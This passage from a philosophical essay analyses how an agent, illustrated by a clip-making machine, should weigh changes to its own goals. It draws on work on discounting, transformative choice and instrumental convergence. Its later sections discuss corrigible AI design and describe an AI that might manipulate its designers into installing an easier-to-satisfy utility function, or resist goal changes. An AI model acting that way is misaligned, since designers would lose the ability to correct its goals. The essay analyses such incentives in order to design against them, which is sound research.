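A lasting shift in output changes the long-run average, but a finite disruption does not. Ryabko and Hutter, who judge agents by long-run averages, use one of their conditions to separate irreversible actions from those that cause only a temporary loss in performance. If v has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reversed each day, the machine's expected total loss is 100,000 clips, which averages to zero over an endless future. With no chance of reversal, the average loss is 10 clips a day. An agent that judges by the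 average would also refuse to accept a truly permanent loss of this kind in exchange for any one-time gain, because even a crate of a billion clips adds nothing to the average.

That is hard to accept, and the average has other defects, one of which is that it doesn't depend on when rewards come. In Hutter's example of the growing reward, an agent with a known lifetime does best by waiting until its last step to collect. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the wait, and the agent gets nothing, which is why Hutter says that immortal agents are lazy.

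Some series of rewards have no long-run average. Hutter describes one with a reward on one step, none on the next two, a reward on each of the next four, none on the next eight, and so on. The running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. If v led to a future like that, the machine couldn't use a long-run average to value it.

### Endless totals without discounting

The simplest alternative is to add up the clips, weighting every day equally. But if the machine runs forever, it makes infinitely many clips whether it produces 100 a day or 90. The loss formula then subtracts infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

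Suppose a go player intends to play in a coffee shop forever. He gains 1 unit of utility for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time. Fast play earns him an average of 0.6 units an hour, and slow play earns 0.4. Both totals are infinite, but he can choose between them by comparing these rates.

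Now a professional offers him lessons. Each week of lessons takes 50 units and a week of playing time from him, and turns 1% of his remaining defeats into victories. The loss is finite and the benefit never ends, so if he doesn't discount the future, he should take a week of lessons. But the same reasoning applies every week after that, so he takes lessons forever and never plays another game.

Discounting gives him a reason to stop. Suppose he plays fast for 40 hours a week and his weekly γ is 0.99. The first week of lessons costs him 74 units: the fee of 50 plus the 24 he would have won. It improves his results by 0.96 every week afterward, which is worth about 95. Later lessons bring in less because he has fewer defeats left to convert, and they cost more because he gives up better weeks of play, so he should stop after twelve weeks.

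An offer to the machine has the same structure, except that the single payment is the benefit and the endless stream is the cost. Without discounting, even the smallest lasting loss eventually adds up to more than any crate is worth.

Comparing two futures day by day avoids infinite totals. Under what economists call the *overtaking* criterion, one future is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The machine should still refuse v, even if offered a billion clips to accept it, because its running total would eventually fall behind. The stoppage is better than the lasting shift because its total is ahead from day 301 on. Unlike the long-run average, this criterion still counts the stoppage as a loss, because the machine stays 3,000 clips behind forever. But the criterion only ranks futures and doesn't measure how large a loss is, and it gives no ranking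 if the two totals keep overtaking each other.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky looked for a middle way. Discounting creates what she called a dictatorship of the present: if one future is better than another, there is a date after which no change in daily utility, within fixed limits, can reverse the ranking. The long-run average has the opposite fault, since nothing that happens before any given date affects it. Her *sustainable preferences* avoid both faults by adding a discounted part to a part that depends only on the distant future. For the machine, a simple version is

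w × (discounted average output) + (1 − w) × (long-run average output),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

With γ at 0.99, the lasting shift means a loss of 10 clips a day in both parts, so the combined loss is 10 whatever w is. The stoppage means a loss of 26 in the discounted part and nothing in the other, so it is the smaller loss if w is below about 0.38. One-time compensation also counts only in the discounted part. If w is one half, the machine needs 2,000 clips to accept v, twice as many as under discounting alone. The compensation is still finite, even though the machine now gives weight to the distant future, where the loss never ends.

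### Whether a finite price makes the loss temporary

A loss of 1,000 clips is calculated using the weights that the machine gives to later days, so it doesn't imply that output ever recovers. One can therefore object that the finite-disruption view confuses the size of a loss with its duration. But the size is all the agent needs if it has the right γ and chooses only once whether to accept v in exchange for a crate. It would make the same choice whether the 1,000 clips were lost through ten and a half idle days or through small losses that never end.

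But the two losses differ when measured again later. Suppose the owner shares u and has a γ of 0.99. A hundred days after the switch to v, the owner still faces a loss of 1,000 clips, the same as on the first day, whereas a hundred days after the stoppage began, the owner has no further loss to expect. Tětek and colleagues measure loss this way, taking the value still attainable from some later step without discounting it for the time already passed, because they want to know how an agent performs for future stakeholders who share its original utility function.

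Changing the discount rate doesn't remove this gap either. Hutter proves that if the long-run average converges, and the discounted average of future value also converges as the starting date moves later, the two limits are equal. His proof covers any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. Even for a very impatient evaluator, then, the lasting shift lowers the discounted average from a late enough date by 10 clips a day, while the stoppage doesn't lower it at all.

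The reasons for discounting also matter. Tětek and colleagues list technical limits, growing uncertainty about the future, and the wish to avoid comparing infinite values. They accept that discounting conflicts with the longtermist view, on which the distant future matters a great deal, and that other ways of adding up value would suit long-term goals better, but they consider those methods too undeveloped to use. If γ represents a real chance that the factory will close, the finite size of the loss reflects how long it is likely to last. If γ is included only to keep the sums finite, the loss is finite only because of that mathematical choice.

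The distinction also affects what the machine should do before the change. Suppose that a hundred days from now a technician could restore u in exchange for 500 clips. Judged by u, with γ at 0.99, the repair would then be worth 1,000 clips, for a net gain of 500, which is worth about 183 clips today. The machine should be willing to give up as many as 183 clips now to ensure the repair, for instance by leaving an instruction and the payment with the owner, because it won't request the repair once it has v. If setting up the arrangement takes no clips, it reduces the loss from accepting v from 1,000 clips to about 817. A machine that treated the change as a ten-day breakdown would conclude that nothing would be left to repair by then.

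## Judging the change by later values, or by both

The loss formula evaluates everything by u, so it gives no weight to the wishes the machine will have once it has v. If the machine will care about staples for the rest of its working life, one might think those wishes should count at least while it has them. Later-value evaluation gives them full weight.

### Tastes that will change anyway

Ordinary prudence seems to support this. Heathwood retells a case from the philosopher Richard Brandt, in which a man has wanted all his life to hear rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but a week before the party his tastes change and he wants easy listening. Hiring a rock band would be a strange way to treat him, even though he wanted one for decades and has preferred easy listening for only a week. Brandt concluded that if welfare consists in getting what one wants, there is no satisfactory way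 to deal with unstable desires.

People also have to decide such things in advance. In one example in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, you can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new water park. You love water parks now, but you know you won't by then. The post concludes that you should keep your money. Erik, a character in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety.

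These examples support later-value evaluation less than they seem to. You could refuse the ticket because you now want to have a good time in twenty years, and you predict that a water park won't give you one. In that case you value enjoyment throughout and only the activities you enjoy change, so an agent that judges by present values would refuse the ticket too.

The two methods give different answers when the agent's present values conflict with its later wishes. Suppose you expect to drift from liberal to illiberal opinions on immigration over the next twenty years, and you can choose now which policy your country will have by then. According to the post, you should choose a liberal policy, because you regard your later opinion as mistaken and not merely as a different taste. The intruder who plans to rewire the reader's brain is a harsher test. If the reader judges tomorrow's events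 by the values he will have tomorrow, he should spend today buying knives to serve those values.

### Arneson's pill

In all these cases, the agent will have the new wishes whatever it does. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would create them. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove these desires, with no side effects, and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so he would get more of what he wants over his lifetime.

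If Arneson scores each possible life by the desires he would have while living it, he should take the pill. John Rawls objected that theories with this result treat people as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for a life with more satisfaction overall. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, notes that Arneson could accept this description, since he may care more about his own satisfaction than about Sam and philosophy together. But if he cares more about Sam, St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, however satisfied it left him.

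The pill may seem bad only because a life of sermons and television is a poor one. Derek Parfit gives an example that rules out this explanation, because the way of life stays the same. Somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before. If satisfying a desire improves a life in proportion to the desire's strength, the addiction is a large benefit, because thousands of strong, satisfied desires outweigh your one wish not to be an addict. Parfit expects that you would still decline the injection.

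Judging by later values can also fail to favour fulfilling an ambition over removing it. Dale Dorsey's character Faith is an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would succeed if she took the last tests. She could instead take a pill that makes her want to remain a pilot. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World to Fit Your Desires?* concludes that if her welfare depends on whether she wants to be doing what she is doing at the time, she fares equally well in both futures. She would then have as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

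A defender of the pill could reply that people are often wrong about what is good for them, especially when they ignore how they will feel later. St. Jules answers that a man who neglects his old age overlooks wishes he will have. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the wishes it would have produced, so he isn't overlooking any future wishes.

This answer suggests counting later wishes only if the agent will have them whichever option it chooses. This rule is one of several *preference-affecting* views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. According to *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, the philosopher Brian Barry made a similar point against Rawls. Barry argued that it is good to satisfy the wants a person actually has, but that it doesn't follow that the person should acquire as many satisfied wants as possible.

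The rule explains why the birthday case and the pill seem so different. Under it, v has no weight when a supplier offers the machine 500 clips to accept v, because v will exist only if the machine agrees. But if a technician is certain to install v tonight, v counts, and the machine has some reason to leave the staple tools in good order. The rule is less clear when the machine can build a barricade that might keep the technician out, because whether v will exist depends on both the machine's choice and luck.

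St. Jules also considers a compromise in which new preferences can outweigh old ones, but only if the gain in satisfaction exceeds some threshold. On this view, Arneson should refuse the pill for a small gain and take it for a huge one. St. Jules rejects the compromise because it would still impose on Arneson a standard he doesn't share.

Asking whether the agent will be glad afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because it may be glad whichever choice it makes. If the machine changes, it scores its output at 140 a day and what it would have made under u at 100, so it is glad that it changed. If it keeps u, it scores its output at 100 and what it would have made after the change at 90, so it is glad that it didn't change. Cheragh, one of Pettigrew's characters, would regret either choice. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards above the level of the novel, so she would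 regret writing it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and regret not writing it.

Later approval is also easy to produce. In a paper on nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices, Pettigrew discusses the worry that a person may judge a nudge legitimate only because it changed her values. Similarly, someone who had forced the pill on Arneson could cite his later approval as justification, even though the pill had caused it.

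### Learning what to value

An agent can sensibly expect its utility function to change if the change follows evidence about what it ought to value. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described such an agent, a *value learner*. It starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and it has a rule for revising these probabilities in light of its history of actions and observations. It rates an action as follows:

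value of an action = Σ P(h, given the action) × Σ P(U, given h) × U(h)

The outer sum covers every possible future history h, and the inner sum covers every candidate utility function U. So the learner scores each future using the probabilities it would assign to the candidates if that future happened.

Suppose a drone has to deliver a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely to be at home or at work. One candidate utility function gives 10 points for a delivery to the house, and the other gives 10 for a delivery to the office. The drone can check where the owner is, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If it scored future outcomes using its present probabilities, either delivery would have an expected score of 5 and checking first would reduce this to 4, so it would have no reason to check. A value learner predicts that it will know the right address after checking, so it scores checking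 at 10 − 1 = 9.

This resembles later-value evaluation, but the drone can't use it to give itself an easy goal. Suppose the house is nearer and easier to reach. The drone would do better if the owner turned out to be at home, but looking can't bring that about. As long as the drone's probabilities follow the ordinary rules for evidence, their average over the possible results of any planned observation equals their present value. For example, if the probability of "home" is one half and looking will settle the question, the probability is equally likely to rise to 1 or fall to 0, so the average stays at one half. Arneson, by contrast, can choose for certain which desires he will have, and nothing he learns from the pill makes television more worth watching.

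The formula also gives each complete history a single number, because the history determines the probabilities of the candidates. We can therefore describe the learner as having had one utility function over histories all along, and its successive opinions about the sandwich as applications of that function.

The safeguard depends on the rule for revising the probabilities. If the drone treats whatever its owner says as evidence, and it can talk the owner into saying "home", it can still pick the easier delivery. A designer could remove the incentive to persuade by making the drone predict its future evidence with a model in which its actions don't affect what the owner says. But the drone would then be planning with a false model of its influence on the owner.

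### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew proposes a method for changes in values that don't follow evidence. He became interested in the problem during his own long indecision about adopting a child, which he thought might change his values. He suggests that a person facing such a choice should treat himself as what Pettigrew later called "a corporate entity", made up of past, present and future selves with different values. The choice then resembles a decision that one member makes for a group.

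A group's spokesman can use his own beliefs, Pettigrew argues, provided that he has taken account of what he knows about the others' beliefs. All the members want beliefs that are true, so none of them has a complaint. They would have a complaint if he used only his own utilities. The person should therefore keep his present beliefs and score each outcome by a weighted average of his selves' utilities. With only a present and a later self, the formula is

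combined utility = w × (score by the present function) + (1 − w) × (score by the later function),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the present self. Present-value evaluation corresponds to a w of 1 and later-value evaluation to a w of 0.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now gives police work 3 and conservation work 5, because police work leaves little room for self-direction. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give police work 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she gives weight w to her current values, 1 − w to her later values, and none to her past values. Police work then scores 3w + 10(1 − w) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if w is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

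The clip-and-staple machine scores 100 a day if it keeps u. If it adopts v, its present self gives the resulting output 90 and its later self gives it 140. So the change wins if

90w + 140(1 − w) > 100,

that is, if w is below 0.8. The later self needs only a little more than a fifth of the weight, because it gains 40 points from the change, while the present self loses 10.

The method doesn't determine w. Suppose the machine will run for 100 days and gives each day's self equal weight. If v replaces u after ten days, the selves with u have a tenth of the weight and the change scores far higher than keeping u, but if v replaces u after ninety days, they have nine tenths and the change scores lower. Pettigrew's 2014 post also treats duration as important. In its example, a woman must decide whether to accept a dream job abroad that will start in twenty years and end a friendship. She now prefers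 the job but will later prefer the friendship, and the longer she will have the later preference, the stronger the case for declining.

Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise shouldn't be further from the selves' opinions than it has to be. If the two selves score the new output at 90 and 140, a compromise of 80 is needlessly low, because 90 is closer to both. Any figure between 90 and 140 avoids this objection. When the selves score several outcomes at once, he measures the straight-line distance between sets of scores, and shows that for any compromise other than a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self's scores. The argument doesn't help choose the weight, since it allows a w of 0.1 as readily as one of 0.9.

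### The nobleman and the parent

Parfit's Russian nobleman is a hard case for any scheme that gives weight to the values of later selves. The nobleman, a young socialist in the nineteenth century, will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that she should regard the man who has lost them as somebody else.

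If the nobleman gives every year the same weight, he shouldn't sign. Suppose he will be a socialist for ten years and a conservative landowner for forty, and cares equally strongly about the land in both periods. The landowner's values then get 80% of the weight. In Pettigrew's milder version, Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. Many people would let the older Fernando have some say, since he and his family will live on the pension. It is harder to see why the young nobleman should defer to a man whose opinions he considers corrupt.

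The 2014 post accommodates both reactions by dividing an agent's utility for an outcome into three parts. The first covers what the agent regards as objectively valuable, such as a just immigration policy, and uses only the agent's current judgment. The second covers pleasures that matter only while they last, such as a day at a water park, and uses the agent's judgment at the time. The third covers things people value even when they aren't taking part in them, such as friendships and careers, and uses the judgments of every present and future self. On this view, the nobleman should sign, because he regards the peasants' claim as a matter of justice.

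The division settles the nobleman's case only by favoring his present moral opinions over his later ones, and his older self would claim the same privilege for his. The older man may be just as sure that keeping the estates together is right. The method also requires information that a bare utility function doesn't contain. The function u assigns one point per clip, but it doesn't specify whether the machine regards clips as objectively valuable or merely likes them. If it regards them as objectively valuable, v should have no weight.

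L. A. Paul objected in the comments beneath the post. She asked about a woman who is happily childless and doesn't want a child, but who would value parenthood and dislike childlessness if she had one. Pettigrew replied that if having a child merely reversed her preferences, the woman would be indifferent between the two lives, because she now gives childlessness 1 point of each relevant kind of utility and as a parent would give parenthood the same. But if she would give parenthood 2 points, she should have the child.

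Paul agreed that this follows from his theory and thought it counted against the theory. To be rational, the woman would have to replace herself with someone she doesn't want to become. Paul thinks people facing such choices want to imagine their possible futures and choose in line with who they take themselves to be. She thinks one can keep either this way of choosing or the decision theory, but not both.

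Her objection is strongest against later-value evaluation. If the weight w is near 1, the woman's present values decide and she could stay childless. But then Pettigrew's theory lets her do so only because someone chose a weight that gives that result. The reply also relies on the claim that she would give parenthood 2 points instead of 1, and it isn't obvious what could make that true.

### Putting two utility functions on one scale

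Rescaling v doesn't alter what the machine does, but it can reverse the result of later-value evaluation. If we halve every number in v, the new output scores 70 instead of 140. An agent using later-value evaluation then compares 100 with 70 and refuses the change. The table shows the effects of similar adjustments.

| Version of v | Daily score by v after the change | Verdict by later values | The change wins if w is |
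|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 140 | Accept | below 0.8 |
| Every number doubled | 280 | Accept | below about 0.95 |
| Every number halved | 70 | Refuse | never |
| 50 subtracted from each day's score | 90 | Refuse | never |

The last row shows that a common unit isn't enough. Pettigrew compares the problem to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both the size of a degree and the position of zero. If the technician is certain to install v, the machine can ignore the zero, because subtracting 50 from v's scores lowers every remaining option by the same amount. But when the machine chooses whether to have v, the subtraction lowers only one of the options. The zero therefore matters exactly when a choice changes the agent's values.

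An agent's choices between gambles are the usual evidence for its utilities. A machine with u is indifferent between 90 clips for certain and a 90% chance of 100 clips with a 10% chance of none, so 90 clips get 90% of the score of 100. This method fixes the relative spacing of outcomes within one function, but it does not fix the top and bottom of the scale. Pettigrew thinks there is still something real to compare, because utilities measure the strength of desires. He thinks this strength also shows in how much a person hopes for an outcome, how disappointed she is without it and how much she will risk for it. Someone who thinks utilities only summarise choices has no such quantity to compare.

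The economist John Harsanyi proposed finding a common scale through empathy. Aneri would rank pairs of an outcome and a person, such as being Ben with a new job or being Camille with a new house. If her ranking agrees with Ben's preferences whenever she imagines being Ben, and likewise for Camille, her choices between gambles over these pairs put both friends on one scale. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe this tradition as a response to the objection that theories based on preference satisfaction can't compare one person's well-being with another's.

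In principle Aneri could do the same with her future selves, but Paul doubts that people can, because nobody can accurately imagine being a parent before becoming one. Pettigrew accepts that the method is least reliable where it is most needed. The machine has a more basic difficulty. If it ranks "being the machine with v and ten staples" by u, the staples are worth nothing, so it would have to set u aside to make the comparison.

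A simpler proposal, the *zero-one rule*, gives every agent's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Suppose the machine's worst day is one without any output. Its best day under u has 100 clips, and its best under v has 90 clips and 10 staples. Each future then scores 1 by the values the machine would have in it, so judging by later values alone favors neither. Any weight on the machine's present values is enough to reject the change, since the new output scores only 0.9 under u.

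Pettigrew objects that under this rule people could alter their utilities by daydreaming. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible outcomes. Each new one becomes the outcome scored 0, which raises the score of everything else, so a lemon ice cream becomes worth more to him each time. Similarly, if the machine merely thought of a factory with no limit on staples, its best imaginable day under v would be worth 500 points on the original scale. The score for its actual output of 140 would then fall from 1 to 0.28, though the factory hadn't changed.

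One could instead look for two outcomes, each of which the present and later selves value equally, and use them as fixed points. Jacob Ross suggested this for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Theories of rights may disagree about how bad torture is compared with killing, but they can agree about outcomes in which nobody violates any rights. The comparison of 100 with 140 relies on a similar assumption, that an idle day and a day with 100 clips and no staples are each worth as much under v as under u.

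Pettigrew doubts that people have such fixed points. Joining the police changes even how much Aneri values eating chocolate or vanilla ice cream, because she knows she will eat it as a police officer, and she now values that life more than she used to. How much more she values chocolate than vanilla may have stayed the same, but that would fix only the unit of her utility scale, not its zero.

In his own solution, *matching intervals*, a self compares changes in value over time with differences in value at one time. The machine might judge that its valuation of a day with 90 clips and 10 staples has risen by as much as the old difference between a 90-clip day and a 40-clip day. That difference was 50, so the day now scores 90 + 50 = 140. If it also judges that an idle day is worth what it was before, the two judgments together fix the unit and the zero of the new scale. Under the halved version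 of v, it would have to judge that its valuation of the day with 90 clips and 10 staples had fallen from 90 to 70.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask this of people, because it doesn't require them to sense the absolute strength of a desire. But Aneri has to choose before the change, and the self best placed to make the judgement exists only after it. She needs to predict what her later self would report, and her only independent evidence may come from people who have already joined the police.

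Others reject such comparisons altogether. Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow denied that one can compare the welfare of different people, and Arneson drew a similar conclusion about the pill. He wrote that if a friend swallowed it by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules points out that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop somebody from slipping him the pill.

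### Agents that accept new goals

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied Pettigrew's scheme to the design of *corrigible* AI systems, which let humans change their goals. His example is an AI that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can keep this goal and make 500 more, or let its designers replace the goal and make 500 staples instead. The new utility function would value each staple at 10 and each paperclip at 0.

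An AI that judges by its present utility function resists the change, because keeping its goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 500. Goldstein gives the present and later functions equal weight. Switching is worth 5,000 by the later function, so its score becomes (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750. Keeping the goal still scores 1,000, so the AI accepts the change. It would also accept if each action had only a 90% chance of leading to the intended goal, since the scores would then be 2,525 for switching and 925 for keeping.

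The AI has to trust its designers to install the function they promise. The designers also have to make the new function "sweeter", meaning that it gives more utility for comparable work. At 1 point per staple, switching would score 500 by each function, and the AI would refuse. If the two functions get equal weight, a staple has to be worth more than 3 points before the AI agrees.

Judging the change by later values gives the AI a reason to change its utility function so that it scores higher. An AI that makes paperclips, for example, could stop making them and look for a way to get 10 points for each one, or manipulate its designers into making that change. In the extreme case, the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model chooses a function that gives everything the maximum score.

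As a guard, Goldstein adopts a suggestion from the published version of Pettigrew's book, that selves should have less weight the more their utilities differ from the present self's. Let X be the score that the new function gives to the 500 staples, and λ the weight of the present function. The AI gains nothing by switching if

500λ + X(1 − λ) = 1,000, so λ = (X − 1,000)/(X − 500).

At 10 points per staple, X is 5,000 and λ is about 0.89; at 100 points, λ is about 0.99. The new function's weight falls just fast enough to cancel the extra points, so the AI gains nothing from a function that awards more. But at these weights the AI is indifferent, so it also has no reason to accept the change its designers want. To make it cooperate, they would have to set λ slightly lower for the functions they approve of, which would give the AI some reason to seek those functions out.

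Goldstein's other safeguard is a penalty on effort, which one could measure by how much computation an action takes. The AI would use the combined utilities only for actions below some threshold of effort and judge all others by its present function. It would therefore count the later function when deciding whether to accept an offer from its designers, which takes little effort. A long campaign to manipulate them would exceed the threshold, so the AI would judge it by paperclips alone and have no reason to start it.

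This works only if humans can keep unwanted changes difficult. An AI that can rewrite its own utility function with little effort will stay below the threshold. It might also split its manipulation into many easy steps, so Goldstein suggests setting a threshold for the whole series as well as for each step. Easy actions that slightly raise the chance of a sweeter function, which he calls "low grade manipulation", would remain a problem. To deal with them, he would combine the two guards so that the possible gain is too small to justify even a little effort.

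## The argument that abandoning a goal is not irrational

Goldstein's AI accepts a new goal because the new function gives it more points. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent could abandon its goal without gaining anything and without violating any requirement of instrumental rationality, the kind of rationality that Omohundro's argument for goal preservation relies on.

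The argument is against one part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to this thesis, we can expect a superintelligent agent to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, even if we don't know what it ultimately wants, because they are useful for most ends. Proponents usually count keeping one's present goals as another such goal, and this is the part in dispute.

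Southan and colleagues distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, a madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button is a suitable means to his end, but one can still ask whether he has any reason to pursue that end. An agent that asks this about its own goals may find grounds to drop them. Proponents of the thesis want it to hold whatever the agent's goals are, and therefore can appeal only to means-rationality.

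### The steps of the argument

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button. The argument that she makes no instrumental mistake runs as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
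2. It requires nothing for the sake of goals the agent doesn't have.
3. On the first day Marian has her goal and paints as planned, so she hasn't yet failed at it.
4. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but finishing it is no longer her goal.
5. So at no time does she violate means-rationality.

Southan and colleagues accept that the button is useful, since keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They agree that an agent can be rational in keeping a goal for that reason, but deny that rationality requires it. Their argument covers only deliberate changes, including those an agent knowingly allows.

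### The moment of decision

On the first day, Marian still wants a blue wall, but she decides not to press the button. She knows the wall will stay unfinished if she doesn't press it, so it seems that she is knowingly omitting a necessary means to her goal. Southan and colleagues call this the *delay objection*.

They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack a necessary means. If Marian poured away her paint on the first evening, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and be unable to paint one. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because then Marian will not later fail at something she is trying to do.

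A critic replied that whether someone is means-irrational depends on whether she takes the means she believes necessary to her goal, not on whether she achieves it, since a person can choose well and fail through bad luck. On the first day, Marian doesn't take the means she believes necessary.

The critic seems right about this. Suppose a woman wants her sister to have her house and knows this requires signing a will, but never signs one. When the house goes to somebody else, she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. She still neglected a necessary means while she was alive. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception covers only the loss of the goal itself, and that signing a will is an ordinary means. But they justified the exception by saying that the agent doesn't fail while she has the goal, and that is equally true of this woman. They would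 need another reason to treat keeping the goal differently from other means.

The strength of the delay objection also depends on how one states the requirement. On a *narrow-scope* reading, anyone who has an end must take the necessary means to it. On a *wide-scope* reading, rationality only rules out the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief. On this reading, dropping a goal is one way to become coherent, which favours Southan and colleagues. The supplement also reports an objection that the three ways don't seem equally rational, since giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

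Even on the wide-scope reading, Marian may be irrational. Her goal lasts until the night, and until then she intends to finish the wall, believes that she has to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. This is the forbidden combination of attitudes, which she would never have if she could drop her goal just by deciding to. A machine that schedules v to be installed at midnight is in the same position all day. The argument is therefore stronger for changes of mind that take effect at once than for a replacement that the agent foresees while it still has u.

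### What counts as a failure

Another exchange concerned Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. A critic argued that she should keep the goal on Monday night, because keeping it leads to no failures and dropping it leads to one. Southan answered that there are no failures either way, because the goal is no longer Ronya's when she declines the cake. Even if she judged Tuesday by her Monday goal, she could regard the refusal as irrelevant because it happens when she no longer has that goal.

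This answer changes what the goal is about. The table lists several things the clip-and-staple machine might count and the score each gives for a day after the change.

| What the machine counts | It keeps u | It adopts v |
|---|---|---|
| Every clip | 100 | 90 |
| Clips made while it has u | 100 | 0 |
| Avoidable shortfalls in clips while it has u, as losses | 0 | 0 |
| Points by the function it has that day | 100 | 140 |

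The machine is free to keep or abandon u only if it counts shortfalls while it has u. It isn't enough for the goal to lapse when the machine stops having it, because a machine that counts the successes it achieves while it has u would lose all of them by giving up u. Southan's description fits counting shortfalls, since on this view abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, even if it satisfies nothing.

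The machine's actual function u gives one point for every clip, no matter who makes it or what they want at the time. An agent that maximises the expected value of u prefers 100 clips to 90 when it makes the choice. For this agent, expected utility theory already answers the question that Southan and colleagues leave open. Their conclusion holds for an expected-utility maximiser only if its utility function contains a condition like the one in the table's third row.

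Some critics thought that Southan and colleagues were assuming later-value evaluation, the last row in the table. One said that they must be describing an agent that either ignores the future or judges it by something other than its present goal, and compared their argument with Everitt and colleagues' theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan rejected the comparison because their argument isn't about agents that seek the most satisfaction and doesn't predict that any agent will change its goal. Unlike the timing argument, later-value evaluation gives an agent a positive reason to adopt an easy goal.

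Other critics thought the argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead of paperclips starting tomorrow. An agent that counts only today's paperclips doesn't care which action it takes. If it looks even one day further ahead, it has a reason to avoid the action that changes its goal. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because the argument concerns what rationality forbids rather than what agents with a certain utility function will do.

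### What it takes to have a goal

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and suggested that critics would do better to attack this part of the paper. One critic objected that the definition leaves out desire. If someone tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report but has no desire to finish it, he hardly has that goal. A system with a goal in the fuller sense has some mechanism that makes it choose whatever it expects will achieve the goal, and that mechanism would also stop it from choosing to abandon the goal.

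This objection helps explain the disagreement, since the two sides seem to mean different things by "having a goal". If having a goal includes being disposed to choose what achieves it, an agent that gives the goal up for nothing acts against that disposition. But if a goal is only an end the agent currently intends, the agent may be able to drop it as easily as a person drops a plan to go for a walk.

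A second critic argued that the agents to worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder. Southan replied that the paper defines a terminal goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would care about things in a human way. If Gandhi believes murder is wrong, he also has a moral reason not to turn himself into a murderer. A person whose well-being depends on a goal has a self-interested reason to keep it. A superintelligence might have no moral beliefs and no well-being, so a thesis about every superintelligence can't rely on either reason.

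But Gandhi doesn't need those reasons to refuse the pill, because he wants fewer people to die. If his goal concerns deaths wherever and whenever they happen, it includes deaths that happen after he stops caring about them.

### Required, likely or useful

People who say that agents preserve their goals may mean that preserving them is useful, that agents are likely to do it, or that rationality requires it. In the machine's case, keeping u is useful because it produces ten more clips a day. Whether the machine will try to keep u and whether it would be irrational not to are separate questions.

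Southan and colleagues accept that goal preservation is usually useful but deny that rationality requires it. In their abstract, however, they describe the view they call false as the claim that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" because this helps it achieve them. The timing problem can't refute that prediction, because agents regularly do useful things that rationality doesn't require. At most, the argument removes one basis for the prediction, which is that an agent must preserve its goals to be rational.

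Southan acknowledged that there may be other grounds for predicting that AI systems will probably preserve their goals. A critic suggested that humans do so, that current systems seem to do so to some degree, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligence will resemble agents we already know, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to cover even a completely alien one.

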